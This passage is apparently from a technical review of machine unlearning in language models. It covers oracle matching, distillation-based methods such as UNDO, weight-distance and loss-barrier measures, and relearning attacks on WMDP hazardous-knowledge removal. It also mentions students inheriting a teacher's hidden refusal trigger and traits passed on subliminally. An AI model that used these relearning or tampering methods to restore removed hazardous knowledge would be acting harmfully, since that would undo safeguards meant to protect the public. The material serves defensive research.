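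| Pretrained without twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The suppressed model was well ahead for the first 300 steps, but the filtered model had caught up by the end. The figures are noisy (another suppressed model fell from 88% at 30 steps to 50% at 300), so the final difference means little. A twist is also a way of arranging material that the model already knows how to write about, and is more like the tendencies that filtering protects against poorly than like a body of scientific facts. The experiment shows that filtering can leave a model without a feature, but not how much that slows the learning of thousands of facts.

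The question is open for large language models. O'Brien and colleagues note that little research has addressed what ignorance looks like mechanistically, and they offer their released models as a testbed. No study since then appears to have probed filtered and unlearned large models side by side. Circuit tracing hasn't answered the question either. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that facts that are easy to unlearn tend to rely on shorter pathways in earlier layers, while facts that are hard to unlearn tend to rely on longer pathways in later layers. But they traced these pathways in the original model, so we don't know whether a filtered model would have them.

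Slow relearning can't by itself establish that a model lacks the circuits for a behaviour, so researchers have to look for the circuits directly. O'Brien and colleagues cite several papers arguing that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that the circuits are missing. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the recovery gap between O'Brien and colleagues' own models can vanish or reverse while every model's outputs stay the same.

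A suitable experiment would give the same prompts to the reference model, a filtered model, an unlearned model and a randomly initialised one. Each model would need its own probe, because a filtered model started from different random weights and may represent the same feature in a different direction. Using the reference model's probe for all of them would favour the unlearned model, which inherited the reference model's directions. One set of probes would test for features of the subject and another for arbitrary facts that the prompts don't contain.

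If a filtered model had the features but performed only at chance on the facts, that would suggest it lacked the information rather than the machinery to process it. If the unlearned model kept the features but did no better on the facts than the filtered model, unlearning might have erased the facts. More flexible probes and relearning tests would still be needed to rule out that the facts remain but are suppressed in a way that is harder to detect.

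## Giving two models the same outputs and different weights

The filtered and unlearned models in the studies so far differ in both outputs and weights, so either difference could affect how fast they relearn. If tamper resistance depended only on behaviour, two models with the same outputs would relearn a subject equally fast, whatever their starting weights. Lee and colleagues tested this in June 2025 by training two models to copy the same oracle, one starting from the reference model and the other from random weights.

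Lee and colleagues took the idea of copying an oracle from *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), which describes an algorithm for image classifiers called oracle matching. The algorithm fine-tunes a network trained on all the data until its outputs match those of an oracle, a network retrained without the forget set. Developers rarely have one, so the full method in *Attribute-to-Delete* estimates the oracle's outputs. Lee and colleagues trained real oracles, which gave them the best target that an output-based unlearning method could have.

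### Copying an oracle that never learned Korean

The reference model had 100 million parameters and was trained on 1 billion tokens of English web text and 1 billion tokens of Korean. The oracle had the same architecture but was trained only on English. Two student models were then trained by distillation, which means they learned to reproduce the predictions of a teacher model, in this case the oracle. The "reference student" started from the reference model's weights, so it could already predict Korean text. The "random student" started from random weights. Both were trained on one pass through an equal mixture of English and Korean text.

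The copying loss was the KL divergence, which entropy maximisation also uses. If the oracle's distribution for the next token is $p$ and the student's is $q$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v\in V} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For example, if the oracle gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the student gives them 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the divergence is $0.5\ln 2 - 0.25\ln 2 \approx 0.17$. The loss is the average divergence over every position in the text. Ordinary next-token training is the special case where $p$ puts all its probability on the token that actually comes next.

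The gradient of the divergence with respect to the student's logits is $q - p$. This gradient is zero once the student's predictions match the oracle's, so the loss no longer changes the weights, no matter how much Korean they still encode.

The parallel experiment used arithmetic and models of about 300 million parameters. The reference model trained on English text and all four operations, while the oracle trained only on addition and subtraction, with extra English text in place of multiplication and division. The problems were equations and short word problems, with numbers from 1 to 50 for addition and subtraction and from 1 to 20 for the other two operations.

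### Relearning Korean and multiplication

The divergence fell close to zero for both students in both experiments. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the two students and the oracle for 500 steps on the forget domain. They used about 8 million tokens of Korean in the language experiment, and about 2 million tokens of multiplication, division and English in the other. They tried ten learning rates, from one millionth to one thousandth, and used the result from the most successful rate at each checkpoint.

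| Model | Starting weights | What it learned to predict on Korean text | Relearning of Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Random | Nothing, since it saw no Korean | Slow |
| Random student | Random | The oracle's predictions | About as slow as the oracle |
| Reference student | Reference model | The real next tokens, then the oracle's predictions | Much faster |

The reference student was ahead at every learning rate, and the arithmetic models showed the same pattern. Lee and colleagues present these results as curves and don't calculate a ratio that could be compared with the 1.5 to 13 times that Rathi and Radford found.

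When a model recovers after RMU, much of the early improvement may only be the return of ordinary grammar. This comparison avoids that problem because the two students start from nearly the same loss, so the reference student's lead can't come from unusually bad predictions that were easy to repair. The random student also shows that copying alone doesn't make a model relearn quickly.

The reference student kept its advantage even though the copying used high learning rates. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning at a tenth of the pretraining learning rate could erode a suppressed ability. Lee and colleagues trained the language students at the full pretraining rate and the arithmetic students at almost twice the pretraining rate.

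A little calculus shows how models with equal outputs can learn at different speeds. Let $z_\theta(x)$ be a model's logits after the context $x$, and let $J_\theta(x)$ be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights. One plain gradient step of size $\eta$ on another context $x'$ changes the logits on $x$ by approximately

$$\Delta z_\theta(x) \approx -\eta\, J_\theta(x)\,J_\theta(x')^\top\,\big(p_\theta(x') - y'\big)$$

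where $p_\theta(x')$ is the model's predicted distribution and $y'$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. The last factor is the error in the prediction, and it is the same for two students with the same outputs. Any difference in the first step must therefore come from $J_\theta$, which depends on the weights. If the middle layers still compute features of Korean grammar, a small change near the output could improve predictions on many Korean sentences at once. Lee and colleagues used an optimiser that rescales the gradient, so the formula is only a guide to what happened in their runs.

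### Seeing Korean without learning it

Half the copying data was Korean, so the random student was trained on about a billion tokens of the language. Yet it later learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle, which had been trained on none. On the Korean passages, the student was trained to match the oracle's poor predictions, so training didn't push it to build features for Korean grammar beyond those needed to imitate them.

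Rathi and Radford's loss-masked model still learned to predict the real ordinary words around the medical terms, whereas the random student had no real targets on Korean text. The random student's slow relearning suggests that the loss-masked model's head start came from learning to predict those ordinary words, and that processing text without real targets contributes little. The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle this, but a simple test would be to train a model on medical text with uninformed targets for every word, including the ordinary ones.

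### What random weights take away

Starting from random weights removes the stored facts, the features and the closeness to the reference model at once. Any of these could explain why the reference student relearned quickly, so the experiment rules out a purely behavioural explanation of the gap but can't distinguish between masking, surviving machinery and distance. The title of *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests that distance alone may be a poor guide to relearning, but oracle matching doesn't test distance separately.

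The choice of subjects limits what we can conclude about facts from the experiment. A model lowers its loss on Korean web pages mostly by learning vocabulary and grammar, which it can learn from almost any Korean text. Hazardous biology includes many independent facts, and a relearning set may leave most of them out. Korean was also half of the reference model's training data, so the reference student had far more machinery for Korean to keep than a model would have for a narrow scientific subject.

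The arithmetic experiment is closer to a test of facts. The numbers 1 to 20 give only 400 products, and the relearning data probably contained most of them. But Lee and colleagues mention in a discussion of the work that the oracle reached only about 50% accuracy under attack, so a lack of information probably isn't the main reason it learned slowly. It may have lacked features for multiplication or needed to see each product more often. The test repeats products from the relearning data, so a correct answer from the reference student doesn't show that it had retained that product.

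A researcher could also test this with invented facts, by putting random birthdays in the reference model's pretraining data, training the reference student to copy an oracle that never saw them, and then retraining the student on half of them. If the student could then answer questions about the other half, those facts must have survived the copying. If it couldn't, but still learned new birthdays faster than the random student, the surviving features would better explain its speed.

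The experiment also doesn't control for the amount of training. The reference student was pretrained before copying, while the random student was trained only by copying. The extra training might help the reference student learn any new language faster. Fine-tuning all three models on a third language would show how much of the advantage is specific to Korean, though earlier bilingual training might help there too.

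Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports a related result for classifiers. Networks that were trained differently at first and then under the same conditions reached similar accuracy, but CKA still showed differences between their deeper representations. This supports the general point that a network's present behaviour doesn't determine its internal state. However, similar accuracy is a weaker condition than similar output distributions, and the different representations held similarly accessible information about the labels.

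*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes Selective Gradient Masking, a method that confines unwanted knowledge to designated parameters during pretraining so that it can be removed. In a bilingual experiment, very little of the unwanted language leaked into the other parameters. In a separate experiment on removing biology learned from Wikipedia, the method resisted adversarial fine-tuning, unlike ordinary unlearning after pretraining. A developer may therefore not need to replace every weight, as long as the subject never enters the weights that remain.

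### Distilling an unlearned model

Since the random student was as resistant as the oracle, Lee and colleagues asked whether an unlearned model could replace the oracle as teacher. Their method, Unlearn-and-Distill, first suppresses the subject with ordinary unlearning, then trains a randomly initialised model of the same size to copy the unlearned model's outputs. The second step uses the whole pretraining corpus without labels. Only the unlearning step needs labelled data, which in the language experiment was less than 0.01% of the corpus.

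They tried GradDiff, entropy maximisation and RMU. Entropy maximisation raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 expected from guessing uniformly among Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. GradDiff pushed the Korean loss to 35.1, so the model was giving the correct tokens extremely small probabilities. Neither model behaved much like the oracle, which had never seen Korean, but the distilled models still relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the oracle.

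Distillation helped least for arithmetic with RMU, though the student still relearned more slowly than the RMU model. RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% after entropy maximisation. Lee and colleagues think the quality of the initial suppression matters, because the student learns some of the ability from a teacher that sometimes gives right answers.

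A commenter on Lee and colleagues' post questioned whether distilling an RMU model differs from filtering the training data. If the model produces noise on text it recognises as harmful and behaves normally otherwise, distilling it amounts to using it as a classifier to choose which text the student learns from. Lee and colleagues replied that small differences in the model's predictions on harmless text probably matter too, but they hadn't tested this. If the commenter is right, the student is in effect a model trained on filtered data, and its slow relearning is another example of effective filtering.

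### Knowledge that leaks through a teacher's predictions

Distillation into random weights doesn't always remove the unwanted ability. In one experiment with TinyStories, Lee and colleagues made a small teacher unlearn how to tell stories involving trees, then distilled it, but the student was still vulnerable to relearning. In a preliminary experiment, also on TinyStories, they removed the forget data from the distillation text, but the student still performed well on it. The same procedure worked better for Korean, where the text to be forgotten looks nothing like the rest.

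For example, a company might have data centres in two places, one of them secret. A developer can remove every sentence about the secret location from the training text, but a teacher model that has learned both locations will still give the secret one some probability when it processes a harmless sentence about the other. A student model that copies the teacher's full probability distribution therefore learns both.

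*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) studies such leakage in settings simple enough for mathematics. Suppose a linear classifier has memorised arbitrary labels, and its logit for example $x_i$ is $z_i = w^\top x_i$. A student that sees enough different examples, with the teacher's logits, can solve for the weights:

$$w = X^{+}z$$

where each row of $X$ is an example and $X^+$ is its pseudo-inverse. Once the examples are at least as many as the weights and span all the input dimensions, the student has recovered $w$ exactly. It then gives the teacher's answers on examples that nobody showed it, including answers that can't be inferred from any pattern in the data. A language model is far from linear, but the example shows why the argument from counting bits doesn't protect a distilled student. The teacher's logits depend on all its weights, so they can carry information about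 facts that the text omits.

The lead author's later post, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, uses findings on subliminal learning to explain why we might expect less leakage. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Earlier work had found this only when the two models shared their initial weights, so a student with new random weights shouldn't pick up traits this way. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that subliminal learning doesn't require shared initial weights, or even the same pretraining corpus, model size or architecture. This removes the main support for the post's explanation but doesn't change the relearning results.

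What a student inherits also depends on whether it trains on the teacher's sampled text or its logits. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teachers with a hidden trigger that made them refuse requests. Students trained on sampled text inherited little of the triggered refusal, while students trained on logits could inherit substantially more. Knowledge that helped with benchmark questions passed to students even through sequences of numbers. Unlearn-and-Distill copies full output distributions, which can transfer more than sampled text does. This doesn't affect the oracle-matching experiment, because the teacher there knew no Korean.

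### Damaging the weights before copying

Complete distillation took about as much compute as pretraining in these experiments. To reduce the compute needed, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It suppresses the model's knowledge of the subject, damages a copy of the suppressed model, and trains the damaged copy to match the suppressed model's outputs. The damaged copy's weights are the mixture of shrunken weights and random noise described earlier with the distance explanation, $(1-\alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\beta N_{\text{rand}}$.

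Lee and colleagues drew the noise the same way they would initialise a new network's weights, so at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the student is a new random model. In the main experiments $\beta$ was 0.1 and $\alpha$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. Distillation continued until the student regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain domain or had trained on the pretraining data once.

They scored resistance on a scale between ordinary unlearning and filtering:

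$$\text{Robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Each $P$ is a model's performance on the forget domain after relearning, so 0 means no improvement over unlearning and 1 means matching filtering. Both robustness and the number of training steps rose with $\alpha$. For Korean the trade-off was roughly linear, and $\alpha = 0.2$ noticeably improved robustness, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched filtering with 60% to 80% of the compute of retraining. Robustness can exceed that of filtering, since Glarou and Jaggi more than doubled the fine-tuning needed by suppressing the subject during pretraining.

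Lee and colleagues measure compute in training steps, which overstates the saving from distillation because each distillation step also needs the teacher's predictions. By the usual estimate, a training step takes three times as much compute as a forward pass, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third. If each step processes the same amount of text, distilling for 60% to 80% of the retraining steps would take 80% to 107% as much compute as retraining. A commenter on the post made the related complaint that reaching even half of filtering's robustness took around 30% of the steps.

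Better distillation might require less training. Lee and colleagues were surprised that complete distillation took as long as pretraining, and suggest that they may have undertrained the original models, which would make distillation look slower by comparison. They also didn't adjust the temperature. In the standard loss, which *Divergence Decoding* (2026) writes out, the developer divides both models' logits by a temperature $T$ before converting them into probabilities. A value above 1 flattens the distributions, so the student gets more guidance from unlikely tokens, which may speed up learning.

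Lee and colleagues found that UNDO can work even when it shrinks the weights without adding noise ($\beta = 0$). Shrinking destroys no information, because dividing the weights by $1-\alpha$ would restore the suppressed model exactly. If the knowledge is gone at the end, the distillation must have overwritten it. But distillation without damage isn't enough, as the reference student showed after a full pass through the copying data. A likely reason is that an intact model can match the teacher by adjusting a few pathways, after which the gradient vanishes, while a damaged model has to rebuild much of its computation from outputs that contain nothing about the subject. The distance explanation also fits, since the damage moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\alpha$ and the repair may leave them far from where they began.

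*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* draws the much broader conclusion that a model's abilities share the same weights, so robust removal has to rebuild much of the network and can't be done with little compute. On this view, enough damage to the network is necessary but doesn't guarantee removal. The experiments support this for methods that only match outputs. They provide less evidence about methods that act on activations or choose which weights to change, and the post concedes that it has no formal argument for why fine-tuning must find the old structure so easily. Jang and colleagues also recommend resetting layers or damping selected weights, which might take less compute than damaging the whole network if a developer could find the right layers or weights.

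### Hazardous knowledge in a larger model

Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion parameters, using the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. They ran seven kinds of relearning attack on each model and reported the most successful one. UNDO made both entropy maximisation and RMU more resistant in every case, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average. When they accounted for this drop, UNDO was no longer clearly better than the other robust unlearning methods they tested.

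They blame insufficient distillation. Gemma-2-2B had trained on 2 trillion tokens, and they could distil on only 300 million, or 0.015% as many. In the language experiment, repairing a model damaged at $\alpha = 0.6$ had taken about 35% of the pretraining corpus. On Gemma they used $\alpha = 0.25$, because the short distillation couldn't repair heavier damage. The original model scored 55% on MMLU, and the repaired ones scored 49% at $\alpha = 0.25$, 37% at 0.35, and 25% at 0.6, which is no better than guessing.

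One of the attacks used UNDO's own method against the defences, shrinking the weights slightly ($\alpha = 0.05$) before relearning began. This was particularly effective against representation noising, a defence that disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful text and had resisted other attacks better. A small, undirected change to the weights seems to have weakened this defence, much as fine-tuning on Wikipedia weakened circuit breaking. The comparison didn't include a Gemma model pretrained without the hazardous text, so the claim that UNDO can match filtering rests on the small models that learned Korean and arithmetic.

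## Measuring how far unlearning moves a model

In Lee and colleagues' experiments with UNDO, mixing more noise into a model's weights made it more resistant to relearning and also moved it farther from the original. If distance slows relearning, a developer could protect a model by moving its weights far enough. Measuring distance requires only the two sets of weights and no fine-tuning. Several groups have tested whether distance predicts resistance.

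### Distances and barriers

The usual measure is the L2 distance, the length of the straight line between two models in weight space:

$$\|\theta_u-\theta_0\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_{u,i}-\theta_{0,i})^2}$$

The sum runs over all the weights, so many tiny changes can add up. If every weight in a 1-billion-parameter model changes by 0.00001, the distance is about 0.32.

Distance says nothing about what lies between the two models. The loss landscape is the loss treated as a height above each point in weight space. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low all along the straight line between them. The points on that line, and the height of the loss barrier, are

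$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_1+t\,\theta_2,\qquad B=\max_{0\le t\le 1}\Big[L(\theta(t))-(1-t)L(\theta_1)-t\,L(\theta_2)\Big]$$

If $B$ is zero, no mixture of the two models has a higher loss than the same mixture of their two losses.

A network with three weights shows how both measures can mislead:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x)+c$$

Suppose the correct output is 1 for both $x=1$ and $x=-1$. The original model has $w_1=1$, $w_2=-1$ and $c=0$, and it gets both right, using one neuron for each input. Swapping the two neurons gives $w_1=-1$ and $w_2=1$. This model computes the same function but is $\sqrt{8}\approx2.8$ away from the original. Changing only $c$ to $-1$ moves the model a distance of 1 and makes it output 0 for both inputs. The table shows the squared-error loss along the straight line from the original to each of these models.

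| $t$ | Output on the way to the swapped model | Loss | Output on the way to the suppressed model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The swapped model has lost nothing, but it is almost three times as far from the original as the suppressed model, which gets everything wrong. The line from the original to the swapped model also crosses a barrier of 1, because both neurons are at zero halfway along it. There is no barrier between the original and the suppressed model.

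### Forgotten images that return

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) argues that an unlearned model resists relearning if it has moved far enough from the original. The researchers used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. They trained their main network, a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, to sort the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They then made it unlearn 500 images of airplanes that look unlike other airplanes. The choice of unusual images matters because a network would classify an ordinary airplane image correctly even if it had never trained on that image. A network retrained without the 500 unusual images classified just under half of them correctly.

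Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned each network for ten passes over the retained images alone. The retrained network's accuracy on the forgotten images did not change. After unlearning by SCRUB, circuit breaking or random relabelling, accuracy rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. All 500 forgotten images were labelled "airplane", so fine-tuning might have restored accuracy just by removing a single block on that label. But when the forgotten images were 500 atypical ones from all ten classes, accuracy again rose to nearly 100% for many methods, while the retrained network's accuracy stayed very low. The fine-tuning data didn't include these images, so their labels must have survived in the weights.

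The networks' outputs did little to predict this recovery. A membership inference attack, which uses a network's losses to infer whether it trained on an image, was right 51.6% of the time after SCRUB, compared with 50% for random guessing. The distance the weights had moved was a better predictor. Networks recovered most easily after the methods that had moved the weights least. Methods that penalise large weights while training on the retained images had moved them farther and resisted recovery better.

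Siddiqui and colleagues then deliberately moved the weights further from the original model. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then repairs the network by training on the retained images. With 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the network by about $0.02\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}\approx66$. Another method, Weight Dist Reg, trains on the retained images while rewarding distance from the original weights. The table compares Weight Distortion with catastrophic forgetting, which only fine-tunes on the retained images with a penalty on large weights.

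| Method | Passes of unlearning | Forgotten images, after unlearning | Forgotten images, after fine-tuning | Test images, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 93.4% |
| Catastrophic forgetting | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

A single pass after the noise gave more resistance than 100 passes of catastrophic forgetting. It also lowered accuracy on new images by about three points, and the most resistant methods generally had the lowest test accuracy.

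Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that distance predicts resistance more reliably than barriers do. There was a high barrier between the original network and the retrained one, which had started from the same random weights, but not between the original and the network unlearned with SCRUB. However, when they trained networks to have a barrier, the networks had a large barrier, a small distance and only modest resistance on CIFAR-10.

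*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports the same association in language models. Its method, REPO, changed the weights much more than NPO or a related preference method did, and resisted relearning better. But with only three methods, many other differences could explain the result, such as REPO's training of the last layer's representations against an adversary.

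Small distances matter most directly when someone rounds the weights to fewer bits. If unlearning changes each weight by less than the rounding step, most weights round to the same values as in the original model. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest this is why rounding has restored knowledge in some large language models. It restored nothing in their image classifiers, whose accuracy on forgotten images stayed level until the networks collapsed at around 8 bits.

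### Forgetting that starts late on the path

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, interpolated linearly between the weights of original and unlearned language models and tested the models in between. For much of the way, these models behaved like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only once the weights had moved past some threshold. On MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter text, the models stopped reproducing passages word for word before they lost the ability to answer questions about them.

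With a threshold like this, fine-tuning could restore the knowledge by undoing only part of the movement. If forgetting began 70% of the way along the line, for example, fine-tuning would have to undo only the last 30%. The threshold may look sharp partly because of how answers are scored. A model that always outputs its most probable token changes its answer suddenly when a second token overtakes the first, even if both probabilities have been changing steadily.

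Recovery can have a threshold too. *Distance Is Not Enough* measures forgetting by extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete correctly once it has the beginning. After one pass of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.000005, the extraction strength of a model unlearned with RMU rose only from 0.035 to 0.047. At twice that rate, it reached 0.461. The weights apparently had to move a minimum distance before the knowledge became usable, as the distance explanation would predict, though that distance was evidently small.

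Cheng and Amiri also looked for straight low-barrier paths between unlearned models and models retrained without the forget set. They found none for most methods, with NPO the main exception. They infer that unlearning usually reaches its result by a different mechanism from retraining. Connected models can still differ in important ways. Along one smooth curve between two models unlearned with RMU, scores for forgotten and retained knowledge hardly changed, but a measure of privacy leakage swung between −100 and +100. Barriers also shrank as models and forget sets grew, but Cheng and Amiri note that this smoothness came with worse unlearning, so a low barrier can simply mean that little has changed.

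### Sharp and flat surroundings

Resistance may depend less on where a model is than on how quickly its behaviour changes when its weights move. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, plotted the loss on forget-set text around a model unlearned with NPO. The loss was high at the model itself but changed steeply nearby. They therefore used sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, which trains a model to keep its objective low even after the worst small change to its weights:

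$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the unlearning objective, which is low when the model has forgotten, and $\ell_r$ is the loss on retained text. The change $\delta$ stands in for an attacker's fine-tuning. For a small radius $\rho$, the worst change points along the gradient of $\ell_f$, which gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|_2$$

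SAM in effect penalises steep slopes. Fan and colleagues tested it on the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr and the biology questions in WMDP. The table gives accuracy, so lower scores mean better resistance. Random smoothing averages the objective over random changes to the weights, and weight averaging averages the model's weights over its training run.

| Method | Before relearning | 20 forget-set samples | 40 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, three passes |
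|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| NPO with random smoothing | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO with weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 57% |

SAM clearly slowed relearning, but 60 samples were still enough to undo most of its effect. All these models scored between 41% and 46% on MMLU, compared with 57% for RMU, so part of their resistance to relearning may come from general damage.

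The theory also covers far smaller changes than the attacks make. Fan and colleagues set $\rho$, the size of the change that SAM trains against, to 0.01. In its first step, the common optimiser Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.00001 it moves a 7-billion-parameter model by about 0.8, some 80 times as far. If flatness explains the results, it must extend well beyond $\rho$. The plots can't confirm this, because they show the loss in random directions and fine-tuning doesn't move the model in random directions.

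Cheng and Amiri later found support for this with a related technique. They averaged the weights of several NPO-unlearned models that lay on one smooth curve, then fine-tuned the result on unrelated Wikipedia text. The averaged model resisted relearning much better than a single NPO model, which they attribute to a smoother loss landscape. They didn't test SAM or fine-tune on forget-set data, so their result doesn't show how well SAM protects against fine-tuning on more of that data than Fan and colleagues used.

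### Which weights move

*Distance Is Not Enough* disputes the claim that distance predicts resistance, and proposes a score based on which weights unlearning changes. The score, named the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap or FRAG, first rates how much each weight $W_{ij}$ matters for each kind of text:

$$\mathcal F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r+\epsilon},\qquad \mathcal R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f+\epsilon}$$

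where $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ are the typical sizes of the activation that the weight multiplies on forget-set and retain-set text, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With $D$ for the squared changes that unlearning made to the weights,

$$\mathrm{FRAG}=\cos(\mathcal F,D)-\cos(\mathcal R,D)$$

For example, suppose a model has two weights of size 1. The first has an input of 4 on forget-set text and 1 on retain-set text, and the second has the reverse. Then $\mathcal F$ is about $(4,\,0.25)$ and $\mathcal R$ is about $(0.25,\,4)$. Changing only the first weight gives a FRAG of $0.998-0.062\approx0.94$, and changing both equally gives a FRAG of zero. Making either change ten times as large alters the distance but not the FRAG.

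The gradient for a weight includes its input activation as a factor. If that input is near zero on retained text, fine-tuning on retained text barely changes the weight, so the unlearning should survive. This argument is weaker if the attacker has forget-set text, which activates those inputs again.

The experimenters applied the idea in a method called Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), which sets about 3% of the weights in each row of the feed-forward matrices to zero. It mainly selects large weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set. They then compared FRAG and distance on 30 models, made by applying five unlearning methods to the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 with three sizes of forget set from TOFU. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the rise in extraction strength after relearning. A good predictor of resistance would have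 a correlation close to −1.

| Models compared | Distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| The 24 without FRP | −0.10 | −0.74 |
| Without FRP, 1 billion parameters | −0.36 | −0.85 |
| Without FRP, 3 billion parameters | +0.13 | −0.71 |

Dropping FRP matters because the experimenters designed it to score well on FRAG. Without FRP, the correlation for FRAG barely changed, while the correlation for distance almost disappeared.

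However, pooling the three forget-set sizes makes distance look worse than it might within a single size, because unlearning more authors both moves a model farther and leaves it more to regain. As the forget set grew from 1% to 10% of TOFU, GradDiff moved the smaller model by 0.31, then 0.61, then 0.77, and the rise in extraction strength grew from 0.17 to 0.35 to 0.43. NPO followed the same pattern. FRAG has a different weakness, which the paper acknowledges. Methods that change nearly all the weights a little score close to zero, so FRAG scores distinguish them from pruning but are of little use for ranking them against one another.

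Two controls give better evidence against distance as the explanation for resistance. One compared FRP with an earlier method, Selective Pruning, at nearly equal distances from the original model. At a distance of about 87, extraction strength rose by 0.079 after FRP and 0.173 after Selective Pruning. At about 121, it rose by 0.049 and 0.144, respectively. Resistance therefore differed at nearly the same distance, though the FRP models had lost more general ability.

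In the other control, random noise moved a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 404, about 15 times as far as RMU did. The model still answered 56.2% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 58.3% for a reference model. Fine-tuning on retained text didn't raise this score, so someone who looked only at distance and recovery would have called the model resistant even though it had forgotten almost nothing. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* describes another false positive, in which some unlearned models regained little of the forget set because their general abilities had already collapsed.

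Barriers were an even worse guide to resistance than distance. Siddiqui and colleagues' barrier measure was zero for all 42 tested TOFU models treated with FRP, GradDiff, NPO or RMU. FRP can therefore give resistance without a barrier, and RMU's barrier was no lower than the other methods', even though RMU is weak.

### A model that never saw the authors

The TOFU experiments also include a model trained on the other invented authors but never on the forgotten ones. The table compares its results with those of unlearned models of the same size (1 billion parameters), averaged over the three forget sets. The attack is one pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten and retained authors together. General ability combines nine scores on retained material.

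| Model | Distance from the original | Extraction strength before | Extraction strength after | General ability before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the authors | 3.0 | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| RMU | 0.8 | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| GradDiff | 0.6 | 0.123 | 0.441 | 0.498 |
| NPO | 0.7 | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.487 |
| Selective Pruning | 121 | 0.124 | 0.237 | 0.486 |
| FRP | 112 | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.384 |

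The model that never saw the authors gained 0.007, while the RMU model gained 0.637 from the same data. FRP came closest to the model that never saw the authors, but lost about a third of its general ability in the process.

The most resistant of these models was never trained on the authors, and its distance from the original is about 3. FRP moved its model 37 times as far, but that model still regained more.

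The comparison also bears on why filtered models learn slowly. The attack data contained the forgotten answers, and the filtered model had already learned about many other invented authors in the same format, so it presumably had the features it needed to store such facts. Yet one pass taught it almost nothing. On the largest forget set, ten passes raised its extraction strength to 0.365, compared with 0.999 for RMU, 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for FRP. Learning new arbitrary facts like these seems to take many repetitions even when a model already has the necessary features. This supports the version of the missing-information explanation in which a model has to see each fact several times. A filtered model that also lacks the features for a science might learn even more slowly, but TOFU can't test this.

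### Why filtered models are far away

The model that never saw the authors is close to the original only because both started from the same pretrained Llama. A model pretrained separately on filtered data would be far away whether or not the filter had removed anything. If $\theta_0$ and $\theta_f$ have about the same length $r$ and point in unrelated directions, then

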